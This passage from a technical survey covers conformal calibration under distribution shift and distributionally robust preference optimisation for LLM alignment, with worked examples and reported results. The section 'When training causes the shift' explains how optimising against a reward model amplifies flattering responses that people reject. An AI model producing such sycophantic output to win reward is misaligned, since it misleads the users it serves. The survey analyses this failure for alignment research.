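The term $B/(n+1)$ is what the new user would add to the average if their loss were the maximum, $B$. If the developer could see the new user's actual loss, they could pick the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps the average loss over all $n+1$ users at or below $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the new user's expected loss would then be at most $\alpha$. The $\lambda$ chosen using $B$ is at least as large, and a larger $\lambda$ cannot increase the loss, so the same bound holds. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the label and 0 otherwise.

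Some losses can rise with $\lambda$. For example, a judge's error rate among the comparisons it decides may go up or down as it decides more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for such losses but still assumes exchangeability.

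### What a shift costs

Let $P$ be the distribution of calibration examples and $Q$ that of deployment examples, including the prompt, the responses and the label. Once the developer has fixed the threshold, "the set contains the person's choice" is a single event. Total variation distance limits the change in any event's probability, so this event is at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ less likely in deployment than in calibration. Averaging over calibration sets gives

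$$\Pr_Q(\text{set contains the choice}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

a bound that Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, also derive.

For example, two groups might see the same comparisons and always disagree. If the first group supplies 60% of the calibration labels and 40% of the choices in deployment, the total variation distance between the group shares in calibration and deployment is $\tfrac12(0.2+0.2) = 0.2$. The distance between the distributions of labelled examples is at most 0.2, so a 90% guarantee falls to 70%.

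The real loss in this example is much smaller. A coverage of 90% leaves 10% of choices outside the sets. Even if they all belong to the second group, they are only a quarter of that group's choices in calibration. When the group grows to 60%, the sets miss $0.6 \times 25\% = 15\%$ of choices, so coverage is still 85%. This calculation uses the fact that no kind of example becomes more than 1.5 times as common. In general, if no event is more than $C$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

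$$\Pr_Q(\text{set misses the choice}) \;\le\; C\alpha.$$

The total variation bound is weaker because it also allows for people who are missing from the calibration set. If a fifth of users come from a group that supplied no calibration labels and the other users are unchanged, the distance is again at most 0.2. But the prediction sets could miss every choice the new group makes, which would cut coverage to 72%.

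A developer who expects a shift can calibrate more strictly. If $C$ is 1.5, setting $\alpha$ to 6.7% restores the 90% guarantee. If they know only that the distance may be 0.2, no positive $\alpha$ is enough to guarantee 90%, and only sets containing every label are safe. Some training methods also protect against every distribution within a chosen distance.

### How 90% on average can mean 0% for a minority

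Overall coverage of $1-\alpha$, such as 90%, does not limit how the missed choices are spread across groups of annotators. If they all come from one group that makes a share $s$ of the choices, that group's coverage is only $1-\alpha/s$.

| Group's share of users | Lowest possible coverage for the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% |

In the worst case, which can easily occur, a method meets its coverage target but misses every choice made by one group. Suppose 92% of people always prefer the longer response in a pair, the other 8% always prefer the shorter one, and the judge always gives the longer one a probability of 95%. With a 90% target and enough calibration labels, the method returns the set {longer} every time. This meets the target because it covers 92% of choices, but it misses every choice made by people who prefer shorter responses.

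The direct solution is a separate threshold for each group. If coverage is at least 90% in every group, it is at least 90% in any mixture of them, so a group shift no longer matters. This requires knowing the group of every calibration annotator and new user, and having enough labels per group. A 90% target needs at least nine labels per group, and with so few, coverage typically varies by about nine points. If the system can't tell which group a user belongs to, it has to use the same prediction set for every group. For two groups who always disagree, at least 80% of the sets must then contain both labels to reach 90% coverage in each group.

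### Giving some calibration labels more weight

For a prompt shift, the standard method weights each calibration example by how common its text is in deployment relative to calibration. Say 80% of calibration prompts concern homework and 20% medicine, but in deployment the split is even. The method gives the homework labels a weight of 0.625 and the medical ones 2.5, then sets the threshold from the weighted scores. This weighting reduces precision, because 500 labels with these weights are only as informative as 320 equally weighted ones.

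Gibbs and Candès name two conditions for this method. The developer must know the ratio of the two probabilities or estimate it very accurately, and the distribution of labels for a given text must stay the same. The second condition fails when annotator groups disagree and their shares change. In the 60–40 example, the texts are identical before and after the shift, so every weight is 1 and the method changes nothing. The method would work if the developer knew each calibration annotator's group and the new shares, because weights of 0.67 and 1.5 could restore the right mixture.

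*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) takes a different approach, with weights that the developer fixes in advance without knowing any ratios. The guarantee, in the form that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives before extending it to other losses, is

$$\Pr(\text{set contains the choice}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(Z, Z^i).$$

Here $Z$ is the list of calibration examples followed by the new one, $Z^i$ is the same list with example $i$ and the new one swapped, and $\tilde w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ as a fraction of the total. If the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution of the list, so the sum is zero and the weights do not weaken the guarantee.

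*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving more weight to recent data. Suppose half of the labels are a year old, with a distance of 0.3, and half are new, with a distance of 0.05. With equal weights, coverage may fall by 17.5 points. If new labels count four times as much as old ones, it may fall by 10, but the labels are then only about as informative as 74% of them would be with equal weights. This works for any kind of shift, including a preference shift, but only if recent labels already reflect it. In practice nobody knows the distances, so the formula is more useful for choosing weights than for calculating the remaining guarantee.

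### When the new mixture is unknown

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) considers calibration data from several known domains whose proportions at test time are unknown. Say that at some threshold the prediction sets contain 95% of choices on homework prompts and 70% on medical ones. Coverage is 90% if four-fifths of the prompts are homework, but 82.5% if the two are evenly split. The method trains a classifier to estimate which domain a new prompt comes from and weights the calibration data accordingly. For a prompt that is clearly medical, it uses only the medical labels, so the threshold rises until the sets contain 90% of medical choices.

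The guarantee holds if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for every input. It also holds if, in every possible deployment mixture, they are right on average among inputs that receive the same prediction. If the method averages its predictions over a batch of deployment inputs, the probabilities need only be right on average in each mixture. Wang and colleagues also propose a version that needs no domain labels and gives more weight to similar texts. They support this version with experiments instead of a proof.

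All these versions assume that the domain can be identified from the input. This is often true of topics, but not of groups of people who judge the same texts. A population split 60–40 and one split 40–60 would give the classifier identical inputs, so its average prediction cannot be right for both.

Correia and Louizos bound the loss of coverage using unlabelled deployment data. The scores of all possible labels are known even when the true label isn't. When a judge gives A 80%, the score is 0.2 if the person chooses A and 0.8 if they choose B. The lowest and highest possible scores bracket the real ones, and their distance from the calibration scores limits the loss. The bound is loose because the bracket covers every case from everyone choosing the judge's favourite to nobody doing so. It also limits only the average loss over all values of $\alpha$, so a 20-point loss at every target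 between 85% and 95%, with none elsewhere, averages out to 2 points. Correia and Louizos mainly use the bound to learn better weights for the calibration data, and they tested this on image datasets.

In *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) object that total variation ignores where two distributions of scores differ, although only the scores that cross the threshold affect coverage. They use the Wasserstein distance $W$, which measures how far scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and prove that the loss of coverage is at most $\sqrt{2LW}$, where $L$ is the highest density of the calibration scores. This bound isn't always tighter than the one from total variation. If the calibration scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each rises by 0.01, the total variation bound is 1 percentage point and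 the Wasserstein bound is about 14.

Their distance splits into one part for changes in the inputs and another for changes in how labels depend on them, which lets their method reduce the first by weighting and the second during training. On six datasets, including traffic and epidemic forecasts, the method cut the loss of coverage to 3.2%, and its prediction sets were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. The deployment data were always an unknown mixture of the training sources, so the tests did not include preferences absent from every source.

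### Calibrating the judge for each group

A judge is calibrated if people choose A 70% of the time when it gives A a probability of 70%, and likewise for other probabilities. If younger people, who make up 80% of users, choose A 75% of the time and older people choose it 50% of the time, the average is 70%. A judge that gives 70% for everyone is then calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within every group on a list, at each level of confidence. If the judge gives 75% for younger users and 50% for older ones, it stays calibrated when the groups' shares change, but not when their preferences change.

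*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to LLM judges on five preference datasets. It groups comparisons by which response came first, which was longer, and whether either came from the judge's own model family. The method uses human labels to correct the judge's probabilities wherever its errors follow a pattern in the embeddings of the responses. It reduced the worst group's calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The other methods in the main comparison achieved at most 36%, 22% and 31%. Agreement with the human choices also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

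Giving the method each comparison's group reduced the error for length by about another third. Giving it annotators' groups might therefore help too, but the paper does not test this. The theoretical guarantee is weaker for rare groups. The labels for correction and testing came from the same datasets, so the results don't show how well the corrections survive a shift.

### Adjusting to feedback

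Adaptive conformal inference, the method Gibbs and Candès introduced, makes no assumption about the distribution at all. It changes the working error rate $\alpha_t$ after each comparison:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the person's choice and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

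The working rate can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the sets contain every label, so no more misses occur, and above 1 they are empty. Adding up all the steps therefore limits how far the average error can be from the target:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, the right side is $181/T$. After 1,000 comparisons, the error rate could still be 18 percentage points off target, and guaranteeing a margin of one point takes about 18,100 comparisons. The result holds even if people's preferences change every day. In tests on stock prices, prediction sets with a fixed error rate often missed the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets stayed close to 90% coverage.

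But a long-run error rate is a weak guarantee. Sets that contain both labels nine times in ten and are empty otherwise would satisfy it but be useless. All the misses could also fall on the same tenth of users. And the method requires the person's actual choice after every comparison, which is the label a judge is supposed to replace. If people label only a random tenth of the comparisons, only those count toward the bound, and reaching a one-point margin takes about 181,000 comparisons in deployment.

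### What the guarantees cover in alignment work

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let an LLM judge decide only the comparisons where its confidence meets a threshold. They lower the threshold step by step and stop before the upper confidence limit for the judge's error rate exceeds the target. With a 10% target, 90% confidence and 300 decided calibration comparisons, the judge may be wrong on at most 22. To measure the judge's confidence, they show it examples of five annotators' choices, one annotator at a time, and average its predictions. Comparisons below the threshold go to a stronger model, and if that model isn't confident either, they stay undecided.

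They tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, with 500 calibration comparisons and a target of 90% agreement. The system decided 55.7% of comparisons and reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 never reached the target when it decided every comparison, and reached it in 42% of splits when it decided only those where its stated probability was high. On Chatbot Arena, the system exceeded 80% agreement while deciding 79.1% of comparisons, and cheaper models handled most of these.

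The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of annotators. If the judge matches the majority 90% of the time and the majority averages 80% of annotators, it agrees with a random annotator only $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the time. Abstaining also makes the guarantee more vulnerable to shift. If the texts stay the same but the labels shift by a distance of 0.2, all the changes could fall on the 55.7% of comparisons that the judge decides. Its error rate on those could then rise from 10% to 46%.

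Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit the average harm in the worst cases, for example the most toxic 10%. They generate up to 40 responses to each prompt and keep those that an automatic scorer rates below a cut-off. They set the cut-off to keep this average, measured by human ratings of the worst remaining response to each prompt, within a target. In tests with 10,000 prompts and a Llama 2 model, the method met targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The less the automatic scorer agreed with the human ratings, the more responses the system had to generate before finding a usable one.

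However, those ratings came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, rather than from humans, and the automatic scorer was a deliberately biased version of Detoxify. The theorem assumes i.i.d. prompts and holds only in the limit of many labelled prompts, and the researchers note that it may fail after a shift. The paper also suggests averaging several annotators' ratings, which can hide a minority's view. If nine people rate a response 0 (harmless) and a tenth rates it 1 (severely offensive), its average is 0.1, so it might not count among the worst cases.

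Some targets are unattainable even without a shift. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a minimum rate of abstention. If a system is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all inputs and may be wrong on at most a share $\alpha$ of those it answers, it must leave at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them unanswered. A judge that disagrees with people 40% of the time must therefore abstain on at least a third of comparisons to reach a 10% target. This is enough only if the judge can recognise the comparisons it gets wrong. If people split 60–40 on every comparison, each verdict has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, so the judge would have to abstain on all of them.

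Kotte, an independent researcher, tested 716 combinations of models, datasets, confidence measures and target error rates. At strict targets, the best of three methods certified only 11% of the combinations, though none of these exceeded its target on test data. When the threshold came from one dataset and the outputs from another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adaptive conformal inference did no better at any of seven step sizes, although it had cut violations from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25 when the data changed over time. Another method had no violations in the 16 cases, but it needs the correct answer even for inputs on which the system abstains. Kotte proves that a method that sees the correct answers only for outputs it releases can't guarantee the target under every possible shift unless it releases nothing. The tasks were information extraction, factual question answering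 and classification, so the results don't cover disagreement over preferences.

### When training causes the shift

Optimising against a reward model makes the responses it overrates more common. Suppose 2% of a model's responses flatter the user in a way that people reject but the reward model scores above everything else. If the system generates 16 responses and returns the highest-scoring one, the user gets a flattering response with probability $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or about 28%, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

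The earlier bound on the miss rate applies here too. If training makes no response more than $C$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, then

$$\Pr_{\text{trained}}(\text{error}) \;\le\; C \cdot \Pr_{\text{reference}}(\text{error})$$

for any kind of error. A response can be the best of $n$ only if it is among the $n$ draws, so $C$ is at most $n$. For $n = 16$ the bound is 32%, close to the actual 28%. For a conformal guarantee with 10% misses, choosing the better of two responses already raises the limit to 20%, and for $n = 16$ the limit exceeds 100%.

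Reinforcement learning can make $C$ much larger, up to $e^{R/\beta}$ by the formula for the optimal model, where $R$ is the range of scores. If flattering responses score one point higher than all others, their share rises from 2% to 5% with $\beta = 1$, to 53% with $\beta = 0.25$ and to 99.8% with $\beta = 0.1$. The KL penalty limits the average change but not the largest one. One kind of response could grow from 0.01% to 10% of the output, a thousandfold increase, with a KL divergence of only 0.6.

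The developer can calculate the density ratio for this kind of shift, because both models assign a probability to every response. Weighting the old labels by this ratio can restore the guarantee in principle, as long as people still judge each response as before. However, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that large ratios require more calibration data and that capping them introduces bias. With $\beta = 0.25$ in the example, 1,000 labels on the original model's responses are only as informative as about 71 labels on the new model's. Only about 20 of the 1,000 concern flattering responses, which now make up more than half of the output.

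Landesberg and Narayan's 2025 transport test is evidence that a change in responses alone can break a calibration. But they instructed the model that failed the test to write badly and did not train it against the judge, so the size of its error does not show how large an error ordinary optimisation would cause.

The tail-risk method's guarantee still holds if a second reward model optimises by choosing among the responses that pass the filter, because the method limits the worst of them. Retraining the model that writes the responses changes what reaches the filter, so the developer needs new human ratings to reset the cut-off.

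## What does training for the worst case protect against, and what does it cost?

Conformal methods limit what a finished system may output. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) changes the training itself, so that the model still does tolerably well if deployment differs from the training data. The developer chooses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of distributions close to the training distribution, and solves

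$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell(\theta)$ is the loss on one comparison of a model with parameters $\theta$. The maximum is the move of an imaginary adversary, who looks at the model and picks the distribution in the set on which it does worst. The radius $\rho$ limits how far this distribution may be from the training data, and a radius of zero gives ordinary training. If the deployment distribution lies in the set, the average loss in deployment can't exceed the worst case that training minimised, apart from sampling error.

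### What the adversary may change

The measure of distance determines which changes the adversary can make.

| Distance | What the adversary can do | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Move a share $\rho$ of the probability from any examples to any others, even ones absent from training | Changes that affect more than a share $\rho$ |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | Make training examples more or less common | Anything that never occurs in training |
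| Wasserstein | Alter the examples themselves, either many of them slightly or a few of them a lot | Changes that are too large on average, by the developer's measure of similarity |

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 on five comparisons, which average 0.6. An adversary who can only reweight these five, within a total variation radius of 0.2, can move all the weight of the first comparison onto the last and raise the average to 0.98. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) solve this reweighting problem for each small batch of training data and apply the method to reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO.

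A KL adversary shifts weight more gradually. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses one in KLDPO, which weights each comparison in proportion to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$. With $\tau = 1$, the last comparison's weight in the example rises from 20% to 59%, and a smaller $\tau$ would raise it further.

Their second method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance. A small change to an example $z$ affects the loss most if it follows the gradient $\nabla_z \ell$, so WDPO approximates the worst case by adding a penalty for steep gradients:

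$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert \nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\rVert^2}.$$

The theorem behind this approximation assumes a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the dataset grows. Sampling error shrinks at the same rate, but more data doesn't reduce the difference between students and pensioners. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the formula for a fixed shift in the population.

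Reweighting by loss also does not separate minority preferences from mistakes. The model expects the majority's choice, so a minority's label and a misclick both have a high loss, and KLDPO gives both more weight.

### When the adversary flips labels

The effect on a single comparison is easy to calculate. Let $m$ be the model's margin, the amount by which it scores response A above response B, and let $p$ be the share of labels that favour A. Since $-\log\sigma(-m) = -\log\sigma(m) + m$, the average loss is

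$$-\log\sigma(m) + (1-p)\,m.$$

Under worst-case training, the model learns the share in the ambiguity set that is closest to an even split. When the margin is positive, the adversary picks the lowest $p$ in the set, and when it is negative, the highest. If every share in the set is above one half, the model should therefore predict the lowest one. If the set contains 50%, the best margin is zero.

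Now suppose that the recorded label is A and that the adversary may flip it with probability up to $\rho$. For a positive margin the worst share is $1-\rho$, so the loss gains a penalty of $\rho m$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} + \rho = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 0.2$ the best margin is about 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of preferring A. Ordinary DPO would increase the margin on this pair without limit. Jian and Yang prove this result for their method, TPO, and show that the best margin is zero once $\rho$ reaches one half.

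For positive margins, the penalised loss is exactly label smoothing, because $-(1-\rho)\log\sigma(m) - \rho\log\sigma(-m)$ equals $-\log\sigma(m) + \rho m$. The two differ for negative margins, where the adversary doesn't flip the label because doing so would lower the loss. This difference matters when the same comparison has conflicting labels. If annotators split 60–40 and the flip rate is 0.1, the model learns a 58% preference for the majority's choice under label smoothing and 54% under the adversarial loss. At a flip rate of 0.2, the figures are 56% and 50%. The adversarial loss gives lower figures because the adversary flips only labels that agree with the model, so every flip reduces the majority's share. Robust DPO for a known flip rate increases that share instead.

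Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let the adversary change only the preference probability. They argue that uncertainty about prompts and responses shrinks as a developer collects more data, while uncertainty about what people prefer does not. A set that covers the whole distribution also lets the adversary concentrate on prompts that hardly ever occur, which makes training too cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated share $q$ that prefers A and allows every $p$ with

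$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The adversary can therefore move the share by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, which is largest for evenly split pairs. With $\rho = 0.03$, a 60% majority shrinks to 51.5% and a 95% majority to 91%. This limit suits disagreement better than a uniform flip rate because it reduces the model's confidence most on the pairs that divide people most evenly.

However, DPO-PRO needs to know how divided annotators are. If a comparison has only one label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the set contains no other value, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating $q$ from several votes, the stated confidence of an LLM judge, or scores from a reward model. For single labels, they suggest replacing 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range, which brings back a uniform flip rate. The method also doesn't cover a shift in prompts alone, because no preference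 probability changes if, for example, medical prompts become more common but people judge each one as before.

### Whose loss counts when groups disagree?

If the developer knows which group each label came from, the adversary can choose the mixture of groups instead. With no limit on the mixture, all the weight goes to the group with the highest average loss $L_g$, so training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta).$$

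Training for the worst case across groups is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). According to Xu and colleagues, group robust preference optimization (GRPO, not the reinforcement learning algorithm with the same abbreviation) applies it to DPO losses on separate datasets. MaxMin-RLHF instead learns a reward model for each subpopulation, then trains one language model to maximise the lowest of their rewards.

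On a pair where 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, a positive margin for A gives the smaller group the higher loss, so worst-case training lowers the margin. A negative margin gives the larger group the higher loss, so training raises it. The margin ends at zero, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. A 99–1 split would give the same result, because the objective depends on each group's average loss but not on its size.

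With three responses, protecting the worst group can make the model favor one response more strongly. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A, pooled training puts the Borda winner B 0.305 points ahead of A. Group-robust training gives the same result as pooled training on two equal groups, which increases B's lead to 0.76. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that produces A and B equally often, the model would produce B about 1,900 times as often as A after group-robust training, compared with 21 times as often after pooled training.

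A group's loss may be high because its labels are noisier, not because the model neglects it. Suppose both groups prefer A, but the larger group chooses it 95% of the time and the smaller group, which works in a hurry, chooses it only 60% of the time. Pooled training predicts that A is chosen 81% of the time. Whenever the model scores A above the alternative, the hurried group has the higher loss, so group-robust training fits only that group and predicts 60%, no matter how many labels the larger group provides.

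One remedy is to take each group's loss and subtract the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that group's labels. In this example, minimising the larger of the two differences gives a share of about 80%. But the developer would need a good estimate of the lowest loss, for instance from repeated comparisons. The correction also changes nothing for the two groups who always disagree, because a separate model for each group could predict its labels perfectly.

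MaxMin-RLHF compares rewards across groups, but preference labels alone don't put those rewards on a common scale. GRPO avoids this problem because adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change that group's loss. But GRPO's worst group is the one whose choices the model predicts least accurately, which may not be the group that the model's answers serve worst.

If nobody recorded which group each annotator belongs to, the developer has to infer it. MaxMin-RLHF alternates between guessing which annotators belong together and fitting a reward model to each group. This requires several labels from each annotator or strong assumptions, as in the earlier case of split and undecided populations.

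Another option is to ignore groups and use a larger ambiguity set over the pooled data. If a group supplied 40% of the labels but could make up all of deployment, protecting it requires a total variation radius of 0.6. At that radius, the adversary can also put all the weight on the 40% of labels with the highest losses, whoever gave them, so training has to guard against a distribution made up largely of mistaken labels.

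### TPO's three radii

TPO gives the adversary a separate budget for each kind of shift. Jian and Yang minimise

$$\max_{\omega}\;\sum_{g}\omega_g\;\max_{Q_g}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\big[-\log\sigma(m)+\rho_S\max(m,0)\big].$$

The group weights $\omega$ may differ from the training shares by a total variation distance of at most $\rho_G$. Within group $g$, the distribution $Q_g$ may change the prompts' embeddings by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho_X$. The last term is the flip penalty, and both $\rho_X$ and $\rho_S$ can vary between groups. If both are zero, the method reduces to group DRO with a limit on the weights. For the two groups that always disagree, a group radius $\rho_G$ of 0.05 lowers the share the model learns from 60% to 55%, and a radius of 0.1 or more lowers it to 50%.

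In each training step, the algorithm first nudges the prompt embeddings in the direction that raises the loss. It then increases the weights of groups with high losses, moving the weights back within $\rho_G$ if they exceed it. Finally, it updates the language model on the altered prompts with the new weights.

The separate budgets make it easier for developers to use what they know about likely changes. A company that expects older users but no change in topics can allow for a group shift without also making the model robust to unfamiliar prompts. But TPO keeps the distribution of response pairs fixed, so it offers no protection when further training changes the responses.

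Jian and Yang prove that the learned parameters approach the best robust parameters at a rate of $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples in the smallest group. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data from that group. If the smallest group supplied 3,000 of 100,000 comparisons, the developer would need 48,000 from that group, and extra data from the larger groups would not lower the bound.

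The theorem assumes that the groups are known and that the model's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed list of features, up to normalisation. Real language models don't satisfy this linearity assumption. The theorem also assumes that the two responses in a pair differ enough in every direction of the feature space, for every group mixture and every altered prompt the adversary may choose. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that training finds the best parameters for the chosen ambiguity set, which may not contain the deployment distribution.

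Xu and colleagues prove the same $n^{-1/4}$ rate for WDPO and KLDPO under similar assumptions, where $n$ is the size of the whole dataset. For ordinary DPO, they prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes only four times as much data. They leave open whether a better proof could close the gap.

### TPO's results

Jian and Yang tested TPO on short social media texts labelled with emotions. The models continued each text from its first few words, and a reward model scored completions higher if they expressed mainly fear. For the preference shift, the test labels favoured anger instead. For the group shift, the researchers sorted the examples into six clusters by their embeddings and made the clusters' shares equal, where they had ranged from 3% to 40%. For the prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym. The table shows how often a small Qwen model ranked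 the two responses correctly, on average and in the worst cluster.

| Test | DPO | WDPO | TPO, group part only | Full TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9% / 77.8% | 84.9% / 84.1% | 84.9% / 77.3% | 87.0% / 85.1% |
| Group shift | 81.8% / 76.2% | 82.7% / 78.9% | 83.0% / 76.8% | 84.6% / 81.7% |
| Prompt shift | 83.2% / 77.0% | 85.1% / 82.2% | 83.5% / 78.3% | 85.5% / 82.6% |
| Preference shift | 82.9% / 78.2% | 84.0% / 81.5% | 82.3% / 79.2% | 85.4% / 82.3% |
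| All three | 82.6% / 76.4% | 84.2% / 78.8% | 82.1% / 76.1% | 85.3% / 79.9% |

Full TPO improved on DPO in every row, but not all of these gains come from protection against the matching shift. Under the group shift, TPO with only its group part, which includes GRPO as a special case, raised worst-cluster accuracy by 0.6 points, within the variation between runs. TPO with only its prompt part reached 80.4% on the same test. With a small Llama model, TPO's average gain over DPO was 1.8 points without any shift and 0.9 to 1.3 points with one, which looks more like a general benefit of less overconfident training than protection against a shift. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were larger, averaging 5.2 points over the four shifts.

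These tests are also weak evidence about annotators who disagree, because the groups were clusters of texts rather than people, and a reward model supplied every preference. DPO's accuracy fell by only 4 points when the criterion changed from mainly fear to mainly anger, which suggests that the two criteria ranked most pairs the same way. A group with opposite preferences would be a much harder test.

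In another test, the researchers corrupted the training labels and used only TPO's flip penalty. When they flipped labels at random, robust DPO did best, as its design would suggest. When they flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, TPO did best at the higher flip rates.

### What other methods gained and lost

Xu and colleagues also used the emotion texts, training GPT-2 models mainly on fear and gradually moving the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation closely matched the training, and WDPO and KLDPO did better as the difference grew. The theory predicts this trade-off, but it doesn't always appear. In Jian and Yang's tests with Llama, WDPO had a lower average accuracy than DPO both with and without a shift.

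Xu and colleagues' results on public benchmarks were mixed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to between 0.72 and 0.75, but lowered the score for multi-step reasoning from 0.44 to between 0.34 and 0.36. These benchmarks have right answers, so they don't measure whether a model suits people with different preferences.

Kim and colleagues reversed preferences at random in UltraFeedback. They used a reward model's scores to compare each trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

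| Share of preferences reversed | DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% wins | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

The larger radius lowered performance by 2.6 points without noise and raised it by 2.3 points with heavy noise. But when 60% of preferences are reversed, most labels on every pair are wrong, so a model does best by learning as little as possible from them, which favors any method that shrinks margins. At the more realistic rate of 30%, ordinary DPO did slightly better than every version of DPO-PRO.

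The other task was to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that must choose which mothers health workers will call. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and DPO won 55.0%. With 30% of preferences reversed, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. The first result shows how much caution can reduce performance when the labels are good. The second is hard to interpret because robustness can explain why noise does less harm, but not why DPO-PRO did far better with noisy labels than with clean ones.

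Mandal and colleagues show most clearly what happens when the radius is too large. They trained reward models on one collection of preferences and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark where random guessing would score about 50%.

| Total variation radius | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% |
| 0.6 | 56.2% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% |

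The best radius raised the average score by 0.6 points, about as much as the standard error, while doubling that radius lost 11 points. The average gain includes a gain of 4.6 points on reasoning and a loss of 2.5 on difficult chat questions. A radius of 0.6 would protect an unidentified 40% minority in every mixture, but at that radius the reward model was only a little better than guessing.

DPO tolerated larger radii. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 61.1% with ordinary DPO to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. On HHH, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it rose from 69.2% to 70.6% at 0.8, then fell to 64.5% at 1.0. The best radius therefore depended on both the training method and the test, so a developer who doesn't have the test data in advance can't count on finding it.

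### Caution about rarely compared responses

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, put the uncertainty in the scores instead of the data distribution. Their method gives each response a range $\hat r \pm \kappa$ around its estimated score $\hat r$ and trains for the lowest score in the range:

$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

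This multiplies each response's probability under ordinary DPO by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$ and then normalises. When $\beta$ is 0.2, if two responses have the same score and reference probability but $\kappa$ is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the model produces the second about a seventh as often as the first. The developer can apply the correction to a trained DPO model without retraining it.

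The width $\kappa$ depends on how many comparisons connect a response to the others, directly or through a chain. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the ranges contain the true scores with high probability if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Collecting four times as many comparisons of every pair halves the ranges' width, so the method protects against having too few labels but not against disagreement. With a million labels, a 60–40 split would receive almost no penalty, even though a new annotator pool could reverse it.

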